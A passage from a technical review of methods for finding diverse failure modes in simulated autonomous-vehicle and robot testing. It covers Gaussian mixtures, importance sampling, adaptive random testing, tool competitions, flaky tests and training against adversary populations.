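The simplest safeguard is a minimum weight. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) notes that once a weight reaches zero it stays there, and suggests a floor such as 0.01. In the example, this would reserve about ten draws per round for B. A floor keeps a component in use but does not help it find a failure region it has never reached.

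Slower updates also help. Testers can mix the new fit with the old one, for example using 30% of the new and 70% of the old. If no scenario from B is selected in the seventh round, B's weight falls from 1.5% to 1.1% instead of to zero. This gives B more chances to recover, but B still declines if A keeps its advantage.

Another approach is to start with more components than the system is likely to have failure modes. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, start with 20 and add a penalty that removes the superfluous ones during fitting. The penalty changes each weight by

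βπ_k (ln π_k − Σⱼ πⱼ ln πⱼ)

where β sets its strength. Small components lose weight, large ones gain it, and the algorithm deletes any component whose weight reaches zero.

The formula can't distinguish a superfluous component from a rare failure mode. With weights of 60%, 35% and 5% and the initial strength of β = 1, the penalty on the smallest component is about 11 percentage points. This is more than its 5% weight, so the algorithm would delete it even if it were the only component on B. Losing 5% of the failures may be acceptable to someone estimating a failure probability, but a tester who wants to find every failure mode would miss one of the three.

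Running separate searches from different starting points avoids competition between components. If a single search has a 30% chance of finding B, five independent searches have an 83% chance of finding it at least once, but they take five times the computation. Baiming Chen and colleagues used a related idea in 2020 to test self-driving cars in lane changes. They used reinforcement learning to train an ensemble of adversarial driving policies, so that different policies could learn different attacks, and then grouped the policies.

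Moss's 2020 variants of the cross-entropy method use mixtures to find a single best solution rather than several failure modes. One variant fits a mixture to the kept samples, and another adds a Gaussian process that predicts the scores of untested samples. Both are meant to keep the search from getting stuck at a poor solution. The extra components can help with this even if only one remains at the end.

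### Estimating a failure probability

Mixtures also help engineers estimate how often a system fails in ordinary operation. In importance sampling, they draw N scenarios from a proposal distribution q and calculate

P̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where p is the nominal distribution, and I is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ideal proposal is the nominal distribution restricted to failures, q*(x) = I(x)p(x)/P, where P is the true failure probability. Every test would then fail and have the weight P, so one test would give the exact answer. Engineers can't construct q* without already knowing P, but they can use the cross-entropy method to fit a mixture to it.

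The ideal proposal covers every failure mode, but a fitted one may not. Suppose there are two failure modes, A and B, each with a nominal probability of 0.0001, so the true failure probability is 0.0002. The fitted proposal draws half its scenarios from A, where its density is 5,000 times the nominal density, and almost none from B.

In 10,000 tests, about 5,000 scenarios fail, each with a weight of 0.0002. The estimate is therefore 0.0001, half the true value. The standard error calculated from the same tests is only 1% of the estimate, so engineers would report a 95% confidence interval from 0.000098 to 0.000102, far below the true value of 0.0002. Running more tests would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

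In theory, the method is still unbiased because a Gaussian gives every scenario some probability, so the average estimate over all possible experiments is correct. But almost every individual estimate is wrong. If the Gaussian gives region B a probability of 10⁻¹², about one experiment in 100 million would hit B, and that experiment would produce an estimate of roughly 10,000, which is impossible for a probability.

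Gao and Karniadakis tested a case of this kind, in which the failures form three regions and one is easy to overlook. They ran each method 50 times, with 1,000 samples per round. The table shows the results at the most extreme failure threshold.

| Method | Error of the average estimate | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Three components | 24% | 7% |
| Six components | 31% | 32% |
| 20 components at the start, with pruning and a broad extra distribution | 8% | 15% |

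The version with three components has about three times the error of the last method, even though it has the smallest spread and so looks the most reliable. Gao and Karniadakis attribute the errors of the first two methods to missing the third region. The same danger applies to ordinary Gaussian mixtures, although the components here differ in modelling a sample's direction and distance from the centre separately.

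### Adding ordinary scenarios as a precaution

A common safeguard against extreme estimates is to draw some scenarios from the nominal distribution. If these make up 10% of the total, the proposal's density is at least a tenth of the nominal density everywhere, so no weight can exceed 10.

It does much less to reveal B. Of 10,000 tests, 1,000 now come from ordinary operation, so the expected number of hits on B is 1,000 × 0.0001, or 0.1. In about 90% of experiments, no test hits B and the estimate stays near 0.0001. A single hit, with a weight of about 10, raises the estimate to 0.0011, more than five times the true value. It would take about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of at least one hit.

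Sampling from a distribution broader than the nominal one reaches distant failures more often. Gao and Karniadakis draw all their first samples from a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces extreme values much more often than a Gaussian does. They then gradually shift to sampling from the fitted mixture.

Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, recommend drawing 30% to 50% of samples from a broad distribution at first, then reducing that share to 5% to 15%. Their final estimate uses only the fitted mixture. The broad samples therefore help to find failure regions during training, but they can't correct the final estimate if the mixture still misses a region.

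### Crashes after a lane change

Huang and colleagues used a form of mixture to estimate how often a car would crash when another vehicle cuts in. They took the nominal distribution from 403,581 lane changes recorded by 98 cars in Michigan. The main parameters were the other vehicle's speed, the gap between the vehicles and the time to collision.

A single curve fitted to lane-change data tends to describe ordinary lane changes well but the rare dangerous ones badly. Huang and colleagues therefore divided a parameter's range into intervals and fitted a separate distribution to each. They then used the cross-entropy method to shift probability towards dangerous values. At first they counted near misses as crashes, and they tightened this definition each round.

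They stopped testing when the 80% confidence interval extended no more than 20% either side of the estimate.

| Simulations | Piecewise mixture | Single distribution | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| To fit the proposal | 24,000 | 30,000 | None |
| To estimate the crash rate | 7,840 | 12,320 | 55,000,000 |
| Total | 31,840 | 42,320 | 55,000,000 |

The paper describes the mixture as 7,000 times faster than random sampling, but this figure counts only the second row. The mixture is about 1,700 times faster if we include the simulations used to fit the proposal. Including them also reduces its saving over the single distribution from 36% to 25%.

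We can learn little about diversity from these savings, because each piece covers a range of values rather than a failure mode. All the crashes involve a car that cuts in, and the study doesn't distinguish between kinds of crash.

### How many components?

Nobody knows the number of failure modes in advance, so it is hard to give each mode its own component, as a mixture ideally would. Adding components also leaves less data for each. Kurtz and Song combined Gaussian mixtures with cross-entropy sampling in 2013 for structural reliability, the study of how likely buildings and other structures are to fail. In *Cross entropy-based importance sampling using Gaussian densities revisited* (2019), Geyer, Papaioannou and Straub compared such mixtures with a single Gaussian and found that the single Gaussian did better.

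One possible reason is that a single Gaussian spreads over all the failures it is fitted to, as in the example with two peaks, so it may miss fewer regions than a mixture that has lost a component. A single Gaussian also has fewer parameters to estimate. Its drawback for a tester is that it doesn't separate the failure modes.

Gao and Karniadakis also found that extra components can increase the error. In a problem with four failure regions, the average error at the most extreme threshold was 4% with two components and 58% with four.

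The two components may still have missed some of the four regions. The problem's defining formulas imply that two regions contain more than 99% of the failure probability at this threshold, so a method could miss the other two and still estimate that probability to within 1%. An accurate estimate is therefore weak evidence that a test set covers every failure mode.

Several methods choose the number of components from the data. *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2018) uses an information criterion, a score that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity. Geyer, Papaioannou and Straub use DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups densely packed samples and treats isolated ones as noise. If a cluster requires at least five neighbouring samples, DBSCAN discards a failure mode that has produced only two.

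Baiming Chen and colleagues grouped their adversarial policies using nonparametric Bayesian methods, which allow the number of groups to grow with the data. The best-known example is the Dirichlet process. Under this process, the prior probability that a new item joins existing group k is n_k/(n + α), where n_k is the size of the group, n is the number of items so far, and α is a positive parameter. The prior probability that the item starts a new group is α/(n + α).

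With α = 1 and 200 earlier failures, 150 of them in one group, the next failure has a 75% prior probability of joining that group and a 0.5% prior probability of starting a new one. A failure that looks very different from the others can still start a new group, but one that looks only slightly different will probably join an existing group even if its cause is new.

### Curved failure regions

Many failure regions don't have the elliptical shape of a Gaussian. Suppose a cyclist starts 20 metres from a crossing point that the car reaches after eight seconds. The two parameters are the cyclist's speed and how long the cyclist waits before setting off. A cyclist who leaves at once at 2.5 metres per second arrives at the same time as the car, and so does one who waits six seconds and rides at 10 metres per second. A cyclist halfway between these values waits three seconds, rides at 6.25 metres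 per second and crosses 1.8 seconds before the car.

The collisions lie along a curve, and a single Gaussian stretched between its ends would have its highest density at a harmless scenario. Several small Gaussians along the curve would fit better, but then several components would represent one failure mode.

Helal and Elvira model curved failure regions by passing a mixture through a normalising flow. The flow bends the space, and different components of the mixture cover separate regions. A flow that starts from one Gaussian can bend it around a curve but can't split it, so some probability always remains between two regions. They also reward each component for differing from the mixture as a whole, which pushes the components apart.

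The method was tested on several artificial problems with two parameters. The table gives the typical relative error of the estimated failure probability over 100 runs.

| Failure regions | Samples per round | Error with two components | Error with four components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 100 | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Four separate regions | 100 | 49.1% | 2.1% |
| Four separate regions | 1,000 | 38.1% | 1.4% |
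| Four branches of different shapes | 50 | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Four branches of different shapes | 100 | 6.2% | 5.0% |

Two components are enough for the ring because the flow can bend them around it. The 49% error on the four separate regions is about what a proposal would produce if it always missed two of them, since the regions are equally probable. Adding two components helped much more than using ten times as many samples. But with only 50 samples per round, four components did worse than two on the branches, presumably because each component had too little data.

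Helal and Elvira used the same strength of repulsion in all their experiments, so the results don't show how much it contributed. With 100 samples per round, training took 70,000 evaluations, which is fine for a formula but would be a lot for a driving simulator.

### Many parameters

High dimension causes more trouble for Gaussian mixtures than curvature does. With d parameters, each component has d numbers for its centre and d(d + 1)/2 for its covariance. A component therefore has 14 numbers to fit when there are four parameters and 5,150 when there are 100, and a few hundred kept scenarios are far too few to determine 5,150 numbers. *Cross entropy-based importance sampling using Gaussian densities revisited* concludes that neither a single Gaussian nor a mixture suits high-dimensional problems. *An Accelerated Testing Approach for Automated Vehicles with Background Traffic* (2017) uses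 a Gaussian mixture to describe traffic but avoids fitting the proposal by cross-entropy because of the number of parameters.

Small errors in each parameter also multiply as the number of parameters grows. With four parameters, a proposal that has the right centre but is 10% too wide in every parameter gives an effective sample size of 94% of the number of tests. This falls to 22% with 100 parameters and 0.2% with 400.

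Engineers can reduce the number of values to estimate. Gao and Karniadakis use components that model direction and distance separately. For a scenario with 100 parameters, each component needs only 102 numbers. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (2020) reduces the problem to the directions in the scenario space that matter most for failure. Both approaches assume that the failures have a fairly simple structure.

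If a scenario is a sequence of events, testers can also choose each event according to the situation at that moment. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, calculate the probability v(s) that the tested car will crash from each traffic situation s. They then draw the other vehicles' actions from

π(x | s) = p(x | s) v(s′) / v(s)

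where s′ is the situation after action x. Suppose another driver accelerates hard with a nominal probability of 0.001, and doing so raises the probability of a crash from 0.001 to 0.1. The method then chooses that action 100 times as often as normal, or in 10% of cases.

If v is exact, this produces every failure mode in its natural proportion. Corso and colleagues found more failures this way than with the cross-entropy method, with both two and five vehicles. But they had to estimate v for every situation, which was feasible only because they used a coarse grid for two vehicles and combined the pairwise results for larger scenes.

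A Gaussian mixture is a reasonable first choice when a scenario has few parameters and the failure regions are compact. If the regions are strongly curved, a flow fits better and still provides the exact densities that importance sampling needs. For long sequences, a diffusion model may be the only one of the three that works. In the lunar lander test, the diffusion model covered most of the reference failures, while the cross-entropy method found none. However, calculating a scenario's density under a diffusion model takes a lot of computation and usually gives only an approximation, so the model is better suited to finding failures than to estimating how often they occur.

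## Which method finds the most failure modes for a given simulation budget?

Evolutionary search, Bayesian optimisation, density-based generators and Gaussian mixtures have each outperformed at least one other method in experiments by their own developers. These results can't be combined into a ranking because the experiments used different systems, simulators and definitions of a failure mode.

### What a fair comparison needs

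For a fair comparison, all methods should test the same system in the same simulator, with the same number of simulations, including those used for training. The 2020 intersection experiment did not meet this condition, because the normalising flow with a uniform sampler used 100 times as many training runs as the single Gaussian.

Testers also need a list of failure modes before the comparison starts. If they sort the failures afterwards, the count can depend on who sorts them and on which methods took part. With such a list, they can also calculate how well plain random sampling would do. If a random scenario falls in mode i with probability qᵢ, the expected number of modes found after n simulations is

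Σᵢ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose a system has three failure modes, which occur in 3%, 0.3% and 0.03% of randomly sampled simulations, and a collapsed search finds the first within 20 simulations but never finds the others. Random sampling finds an average of 0.9 modes after 50 simulations, 1.2 after 100 and 2.2 after 1,000. The collapsed search, with one mode, is slightly ahead at 50 simulations and far behind at 1,000. Because the ranking can change with the budget, a comparison should report the number of modes found at several budgets.

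Each method also needs several runs, because luck affects the outcome. Researchers often use a rank test to check whether luck alone could explain a difference. With three runs for each of two methods, there are 20 ways to divide the six ranks between them. Even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, the p-value is 2/20, or 10%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Four runs per method can lower it to 3%, and six to 0.2%. Rank tests ignore the size of the gap, though, and a wide gap can be convincing after three runs, as it was between Chen and colleagues' two-stage search and AV-Fuzzer.

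| Comparison | Simulations per run | Runs per method | Failure modes listed beforehand | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fontaine and Nikolaidis, robot arm | 10,000 | 5 | No, only grid cells | Yes |
| Awasthi and colleagues, motion planner | Up to 150 | 10 | Yes, from a full grid | No |
| Chen and colleagues, Apollo | 1,600 | 3 | No, sorted by eye | Only for parts of their own search |
| Humeniuk and colleagues, highway policies | 4,000 | At least 10 | No, clustered afterwards | Only for the starting conditions |

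None of these comparisons meets every condition. The random baseline matters most when a search has only a small advantage, as the genetic algorithm did in the Dynasto experiments.

### Competitions between test generators

The annual workshop on Search-Based and Fuzz Testing (SBFT) provides some of the few comparisons run by people other than the tools' developers. In 2023 and 2024, entrants had to generate roads on which a simulated car leaves its lane. The organisers tested two driving systems, BeamNG.AI, which is given the whole road in advance, and Dave-2, a neural network that steers from camera images. Each tool had three hours per run and five or six runs per system.

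*SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) scored diversity with a grid. Its four descriptors, each divided into ten intervals, were the number of directions the road takes, its sharpest curve, the variation in steering and the car's average position in the lane. A tool's score was the number of cells in which it found failures, divided by the number in which any tool did. CRAG won with a total of 0.222 over the two systems, ahead of RIGAA with 0.151 and four other tools. But CRAG also found the most failures, which may account for part of its lead.

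In 2024, as Biagiola and Klikovits (2024), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, describe, the organisers added a second measure. They pooled all the failures, sorted them into clusters and calculated

diversity = 0.5 × grid coverage + 0.25 × cluster coverage + 0.25 × entropy

The entropy is the evenness index that Böhme borrowed from ecology, except that it includes all the clusters, not just those the tool reached. The table shows averages per run.

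| Tool | Failures, BeamNG.AI | Diversity, BeamNG.AI | Failures, Dave-2 | Diversity, Dave-2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 41.2 | 0.29 | 16.8 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| AmbieGenVAE | 48.8 | 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| OptAngle | 167.2 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

On BeamNG.AI, OptAngle found four times as many failures as CRAG but reached only 15% of the clusters, compared with CRAG's 24%. As in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the number of failures was a poor predictor of their variety. CRAG won because of its results on Dave-2, where it found more than five times as many failures as either of the other methods and so had more chances to reach new clusters.

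CRAG, which won in both years, belongs to none of the four families. It describes a road by the lengths and curvatures of its segments, works through combinations of these values, and then looks for a specific road that fits each combination, so variety is built into the inputs from the start. AmbieGenVAE and RIGAA both use evolutionary search. Neither year's report describes an entrant that uses Bayesian optimisation or a Gaussian mixture.

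The competitions also don't meet some of the conditions for a fair comparison. The reports include no random baseline or significance test, and Biagiola and Klikovits don't specify whether AmbieGenVAE's pre-training counted towards its three hours. The clusters are also very fine-grained. A tool that reaches a share c of K clusters can't have an entropy above log(cK)/log K. AmbieGenVAE reached 26% of the clusters on BeamNG.AI with an entropy of 0.70, which is possible only if there were more than 75 clusters. A car on an empty two-lane road is unlikely to have that many separate faults.

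The self-driving competition has since stopped comparing test generators. Entrants selected from existing tests in 2025 and put them in order in 2026. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the only entrant that year placed failing tests earlier than a random order did. But it produced an order for only 5,941 of 41,600 test suites.

In a parallel competition for drones, entrants still generate new tests, placing obstacles so that a drone flies within 1.5 metres of one. Shrinah and Eder (2025), in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, describe the overall winner of the 2025 contests, which generates its tests at random. It runs each test in a rough simulator, about ten times faster than the full one, and passes on only those that look dangerous. Another entrant was an evolutionary tool, which Lechthaler, Prandi and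 colleagues (2025) describe in *Evolv-1 at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition*.

Shrinah and Eder knew how the drone's planner chooses a path, and they arranged two obstacles to force it into an S-shaped flight. Only details such as the size and angle of the obstacles are random, so their result does not show that plain random sampling beats search. It suggests that a well-chosen scenario space can matter more than the search algorithm, but a generator built around one manoeuvre may miss failures that arise in other ways.

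### A shared platform for driving tests

Testing methods are hard to compare outside competitions, partly because many tools depend on particular software. AV-Fuzzer, for example, was built for LGSVL, a simulator that is no longer maintained. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) presents a common platform based on CARLA, with 12 driving systems and five testing methods. The platform describes every scenario in basic terms, such as the list of points a vehicle will drive through, so that different methods can search the same space. It also runs simulations in parallel, and the number of completed tests rose almost in proportion to the number of simulators.

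Cheng and colleagues have so far published examples of failures and plan a systematic comparison. Drivora's search engine follows the usual steps of an evolutionary algorithm, so adding a Bayesian optimiser or a trained generator would probably take more work than adding another genetic algorithm. The platform makes it easier to use the same system and simulator for every method, but testers still have to agree on how to count failure modes.

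### Does spreading tests out cost more than it saves?

Adaptive random testing, which PToP uses to vary its scenes, chooses each test by measuring the distance from several random candidates to every earlier test. Arcuri and Briand argued in *Adaptive random testing* (2011) that the method has little practical use because calculating the distances takes so long. They used nearly ten trillion tests and 3,727 programs with deliberately inserted faults. For one fault in a program that classifies triangles, random testing took 10.3 milliseconds on average to find a failure, and adaptive random testing took 47.7 minutes.

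Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella (2024), in *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams*, set out the argument in detail. If a fraction θ of inputs fail, random testing needs 1/θ tests on average to find a failure. Suppose that spreading the tests out halves this number to n = 1/(2θ). With w candidates per test, the method has to calculate about wn²/2 distances to save n tests. It therefore saves time only if

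time for one test / time for one distance > w(n − 1)/2

For the triangle fault, the failure rate θ was 0.0000151. With ten candidates for each test, adaptive random testing would find the fault faster than random testing only if running a test took more than about 165,000 times as long as calculating a distance, which Arcuri and Briand considered very unlikely.

Driving simulations easily meet this condition. If calculating one distance takes a microsecond, the break-even test length is 0.17 seconds. A tester who runs 4,000 simulations of two minutes each needs 133 hours of simulation and about 80 seconds of distance calculations. The calculations would cancel out the time saved only after about 24 million simulations, which would take one machine about 90 years to run.

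The benefit of adaptive random testing is more doubtful than its overhead. For the triangle fault, it didn't need significantly fewer tests than random testing. Arcuri and Briand found that it was more likely to reveal a failure when the number of tests was small, as is usual with a slow simulator, but they considered the gain too small to matter. Bertrand Meyer, who tests software with naturally occurring faults, rejected such conclusions in *Testing insights* (2011) because they rested on artificial faults. The same objection would apply to planting faults in a driving system to obtain a list of failure modes.

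Distance also becomes less useful as parameters are added. For random scenarios with three parameters, the standard deviation of the distance between two scenarios is about 38% of the average distance. With 60 parameters it is only 8%, so the furthest of ten candidates is hardly more unusual than the rest. PToP benefited from adaptive random testing, but it used only three parameters per road user.

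Biagiola and colleagues write each test as a string of symbols, count the short sequences that have already occurred, and choose the candidate that makes the counts most even. This saves computing time because it doesn't require pairwise distances. On six web applications, the method covered four times as many distinct targets as random testing and 3.5 times as many as the distance-based method. Driving tests don't need the time saving, but the method could still help when scenarios are lists of manoeuvres of different lengths, which ordinary Euclidean distance can't compare.

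### When the same scenario passes and fails

A scenario is flaky if the car passes in one run and fails in another even though nothing changed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, a 2026 paper, attributes flakiness to the simulator's physics calculations, its image rendering and processes that run at the same time.

Estimates of how often simulated driving tests are flaky differ widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found about a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA to be potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a rate of 1% to 5%, depending on how failure is defined.

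Even a low rate of false failures can greatly inflate a count of distinct failures. Suppose a search runs 4,000 scenarios, of which 100 contain real failures that fall into five cells of a 100-cell grid. If glitches make 1% of the other 3,900 scenarios fail, they add 39 false failures. Spread at random over the grid, these raise the number of cells with a failure from five to about 36. The count will be inflated more for a method that explores widely than for one that keeps returning to a single failure region, so flakiness can make the first method's advantage in diversity look larger than it is.

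Rerunning every failure once would take 139 extra simulations, or 3.5% of the budget. Discarding the scenarios that pass the rerun would remove nearly all the false failures if glitches are independent, but it would also remove real faults. A car that hits a pedestrian in three of ten identical runs is dangerous, and engineers need to know the rate. Testers can run doubtful cases about ten times and record how often they fail.

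Rerunning a test doesn't help identify a simulator error that occurs every time. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) discusses running tests in two simulators and giving priority to those with the same result in both. This requires more computation and a driving system that works in both simulators. It can also give low priority to a real failure that only the more accurate simulator reproduces.

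### Why practitioners find these methods hard to adopt

A carmaker needs more from a method than many failure modes per simulation. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at one large automotive company. The practitioners first chose their most important questions, which were about how to test systems that use a single neural network for all of driving and how to argue that testing is complete. Song and colleagues then selected 17 relevant papers, 16 of them on generating critical scenarios, and presented a summary of each.

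The practitioners considered most of the methods relevant, and their company already used some similar ones. But they were concerned about the number of parameters, because even simple traffic situations need many, and they often doubted that the scenarios were realistic. They also found that methods with several stages would be hard to fit into their existing tools. A more basic obstacle was that many of the company's scenarios are recordings of real drives, which its software can't freely modify, so a search algorithm has nothing to vary.

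They particularly valued a method that calculates the hardest situations a car should still be able to handle, because differences between systems are clearest in those situations. They found scenarios from one reinforcement learning method hard to interpret. They also wanted a common framework for comparing methods.

These opinions come from practitioners at one company, who judged summaries instead of trying the tools. Still, they identified costs that comparing methods by number of simulations leaves out. A method that needs half as many simulations may not save a company anything if it takes engineers months to install.

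### Choosing a method

The best method depends on the problem. A tester with four parameters and 300 slow simulations could use Bayesian optimisation with an exploration rule. With 5,000 simulations and two meaningful descriptors, MAP-Elites is a better fit. In both cases, spending part of the budget on random sampling provides a baseline and may find failures that the main method misses. These numbers are rough guides based on the experiments in earlier sections.

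| Method | Parameters | Simulations | Descriptors or distance measure | Gradients | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Any number | About 3/q for a 95% chance of finding a mode with probability q | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, if it samples ordinary operation |
| Adaptive random testing | Few | Hundreds or more | Distance measure | Not needed | No |
| Genetic algorithm with fitness sharing | About ten | Thousands | Distance measure and radius | Not needed | No |
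| MAP-Elites | Many, with two or three descriptors | Thousands | Descriptors | Not needed | No |
| Bayesian optimisation with exploration | Fewer than ten | Tens to about 1,000 | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, with Moss and colleagues' method |
| Normalising flow with adaptive sampler | About four | Thousands | Not needed | Estimated from extra simulations | Yes, as a proposal for importance sampling |
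| Stein variational gradient descent | Few | Hundreds, with a learned model of risk | Distance measure | Needed, from the simulator or a learned model | No |
| Gaussian mixture with cross-entropy method | Few, with compact failure regions | Thousands to tens of thousands | Not needed | Not needed | Yes |
| Diffusion model | Hundreds | About 100,000 | Not needed | Not needed | Difficult, because densities are approximate |

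## Does testing on diverse failures lead to a system that generalises better?

Finding more failure modes shows testers more of what is wrong with a car, but the car improves only if developers can use those failures to fix it. When a neural network drives the car, developers usually retrain it on the failures and hope that it will also handle dangers that were not in its training. Several experiments have tested parts of this idea, with mixed results.

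### High scores on a familiar benchmark

Diverse failures are necessary only if driving systems overfit to the scenarios that developers work with. Evidence that they do comes from nuPlan, the dataset of real driving that CaDRE took its scenes from. Developers also use nuPlan to benchmark planners, the part of the driving software that decides where the car goes next.

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduces interPlan, a set of 80 scenarios made by editing nuPlan scenes. The car has to get past a construction site, a crash or a parked vehicle, react to pedestrians who step into the road, or change lanes in light, medium or heavy traffic. The paper compares eight planners' scores, out of 100, on ordinary nuPlan scenarios and on interPlan, without retraining the planners.

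| Planner | Type | nuPlan | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 |
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 31 |
| IDM+MOBIL | Rules | 75 | 31 |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 |
| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 10 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 25 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 4 |

Every planner lost more than half its points, but overfitting is only one possible reason. PDM-Closed, which won the nuPlan challenge, cannot change lanes, so it gets stuck behind many of the obstacles. interPlan also has stricter scoring, which gives a car that gets stuck zero for the whole scenario. And harder scenarios would lower the scores of any planner, including one not tuned to nuPlan.

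The pedestrian scenarios are better evidence because a car can pass them by braking. PDM-Closed beats IDM, a simple formula for following other vehicles, 92 to 77 on ordinary scenarios, but loses 48 to 66 when pedestrians step out. PDM-Closed looks only two seconds ahead when it compares possible speeds, and in two of the ten pedestrian scenarios it reacts to the pedestrian too late to avoid a collision. The short horizon evidently does little harm on ordinary nuPlan scenarios. We would expect an overfitted design to do better on the benchmark and worse on an unfamiliar danger, as PDM-Closed does, although ten scenarios are very few.

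Searching nuPlan for difficult cases would not have revealed these weaknesses. The paper's search found 51 ordinary scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 28 of them, the cause was a simulation error or unrealistic behaviour by other vehicles, and in 13 the planner made a basic mistake, such as getting stuck at a stop line. None required the car to negotiate a lane change. As in the example with two failure regions, more tests from the same source could not reveal failures in situations that the source did not contain.

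Later planners do much better on interPlan. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a planner that combines rules with a language model and scores 74. Its rule-based part, which can change lanes, nearly doubled the previous best score for a planner that uses only rules. This suggests that missing abilities caused much of the original drop. But developers can now study interPlan's 80 scenarios too, so a high score may not carry over to other unfamiliar situations.

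### Training against one adversary or several

The most direct test of whether varied opponents help comes from robotics. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots to move forward while a second neural network, the adversary, added its own commands to the robot's joint commands. The added commands could have up to a quarter of the robot's maximum strength. The adversary earned a reward whenever the robot lost one, so it learned to do whatever harmed the robot most.

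Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot that walks east in a strong wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push north, and it may fall when the wind stops or changes direction. If several adversaries control the wind, one can exploit this habit by blowing from the south, so the robot has to learn to handle wind from both directions.

The algorithm picks one adversary at random for each training episode. The adversaries start with different random weights, but nothing else encourages them to differ. The total amount of training is the same for every population size, so with five adversaries, each gets a fifth of the training that a single one would.

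In the first test, the robots faced adversaries from other training runs. Robots trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against the others. Robots trained against three generally coped with unfamiliar adversaries.

The second test used disturbances that the adversaries probably could not produce. For each robot, Vinitsky and colleagues tested eight combinations of high and low friction for different body parts and the floor. The table gives the average reward over these combinations and ten training runs. The last column is for robots trained without an adversary but with randomly varied mass and friction, a method called domain randomisation.

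| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random mass and friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah (two legs) | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against three adversaries instead of one improved performance by 75% for Hopper, 7% for Half-Cheetah and 2% for Ant. Five adversaries improved performance further for Half-Cheetah but were no better than one for Ant. Vinitsky and colleagues tried up to eleven adversaries on Hopper, and the reward stopped rising after three. They suspect that the adversaries in larger populations had too little practice.

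Hopper's large average gain comes almost entirely from one kind of test. Five of its tests give the foot low friction and three give it high friction. Averaging the individual results for each group gives these approximate rewards:

| Friction of Hopper's foot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random mass and friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (five tests) | 420 | 1,170 | 2,190 | 2,150 | 1,610 |
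| High (three tests) | 560 | 500 | 600 | 590 | 1,680 |

(This grouping assumes that the paper swaps the labels of the last two tests, which its results list in the wrong order. Otherwise, one test in each group would not fit the pattern.)

Three adversaries nearly doubled the reward compared with one when the robot's foot had low friction, but were hardly better than no adversary when it had high friction. Domain randomisation, which varied friction directly, worked about equally well in both cases. Using more adversaries that can only interfere with the joints may therefore still leave the robot unprepared for another kind of disturbance.

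In three of Ant's tests, robots trained against one adversary did better than those trained against three or five. In one of these tests, the rewards were 730, 600 and 560 respectively, but they varied so much between training runs that the differences could be due to chance.

The experiment changed the number of adversaries but did not measure how different they were. Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theoretical explanation for the improvement. The adversaries may have specialised, as in the wind example, or a larger population may have been more likely to contain a strong one. Only the first explanation would support training on diverse failures.

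### When varied failures are hard to learn from

In the 2020 intersection experiment, Ding and colleagues trained two versions of each of six reinforcement learning agents, one with cyclists placed uniformly at random and the other with cyclists from their generator, which covers several collision patterns. They then tested both versions on both types of scenario.

On uniformly drawn scenarios, the two versions performed about equally well, so training on dangerous scenarios did not noticeably harm ordinary driving. On the generated scenarios, the DDPG, DQN and SAC agents improved a little with training. PPO and A2C did not improve, and their collision rates rose during training. The sixth agent, which learns to predict how the scene will develop and plans around it, avoided collisions well even without training on generated scenarios.

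Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to how the agents learn. DDPG, DQN and SAC store past experience and keep learning from it, whereas PPO and A2C learn only from their latest runs. Suppose one batch of runs contains mostly cyclists crossing ahead of the car, and the next mostly cyclists approaching from behind. The first teaches the agent to brake, which may be wrong in the second, so each update could undo part of the previous one. An agent with stored experience can learn from both situations at once.

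If this explanation is correct, adding failure modes can make training worse unless the learning method preserves what the system learned from earlier ones. PPO does not always have this problem, since Vinitsky and colleagues also used it and their robots benefited from several adversaries. They updated the robot after every 100,000 simulation steps, and an episode lasted at most 1,000. Each update therefore used at least 100 episodes, or about 33 per adversary in a population of three. Batches that include every failure mode might also help PPO in the intersection experiment.

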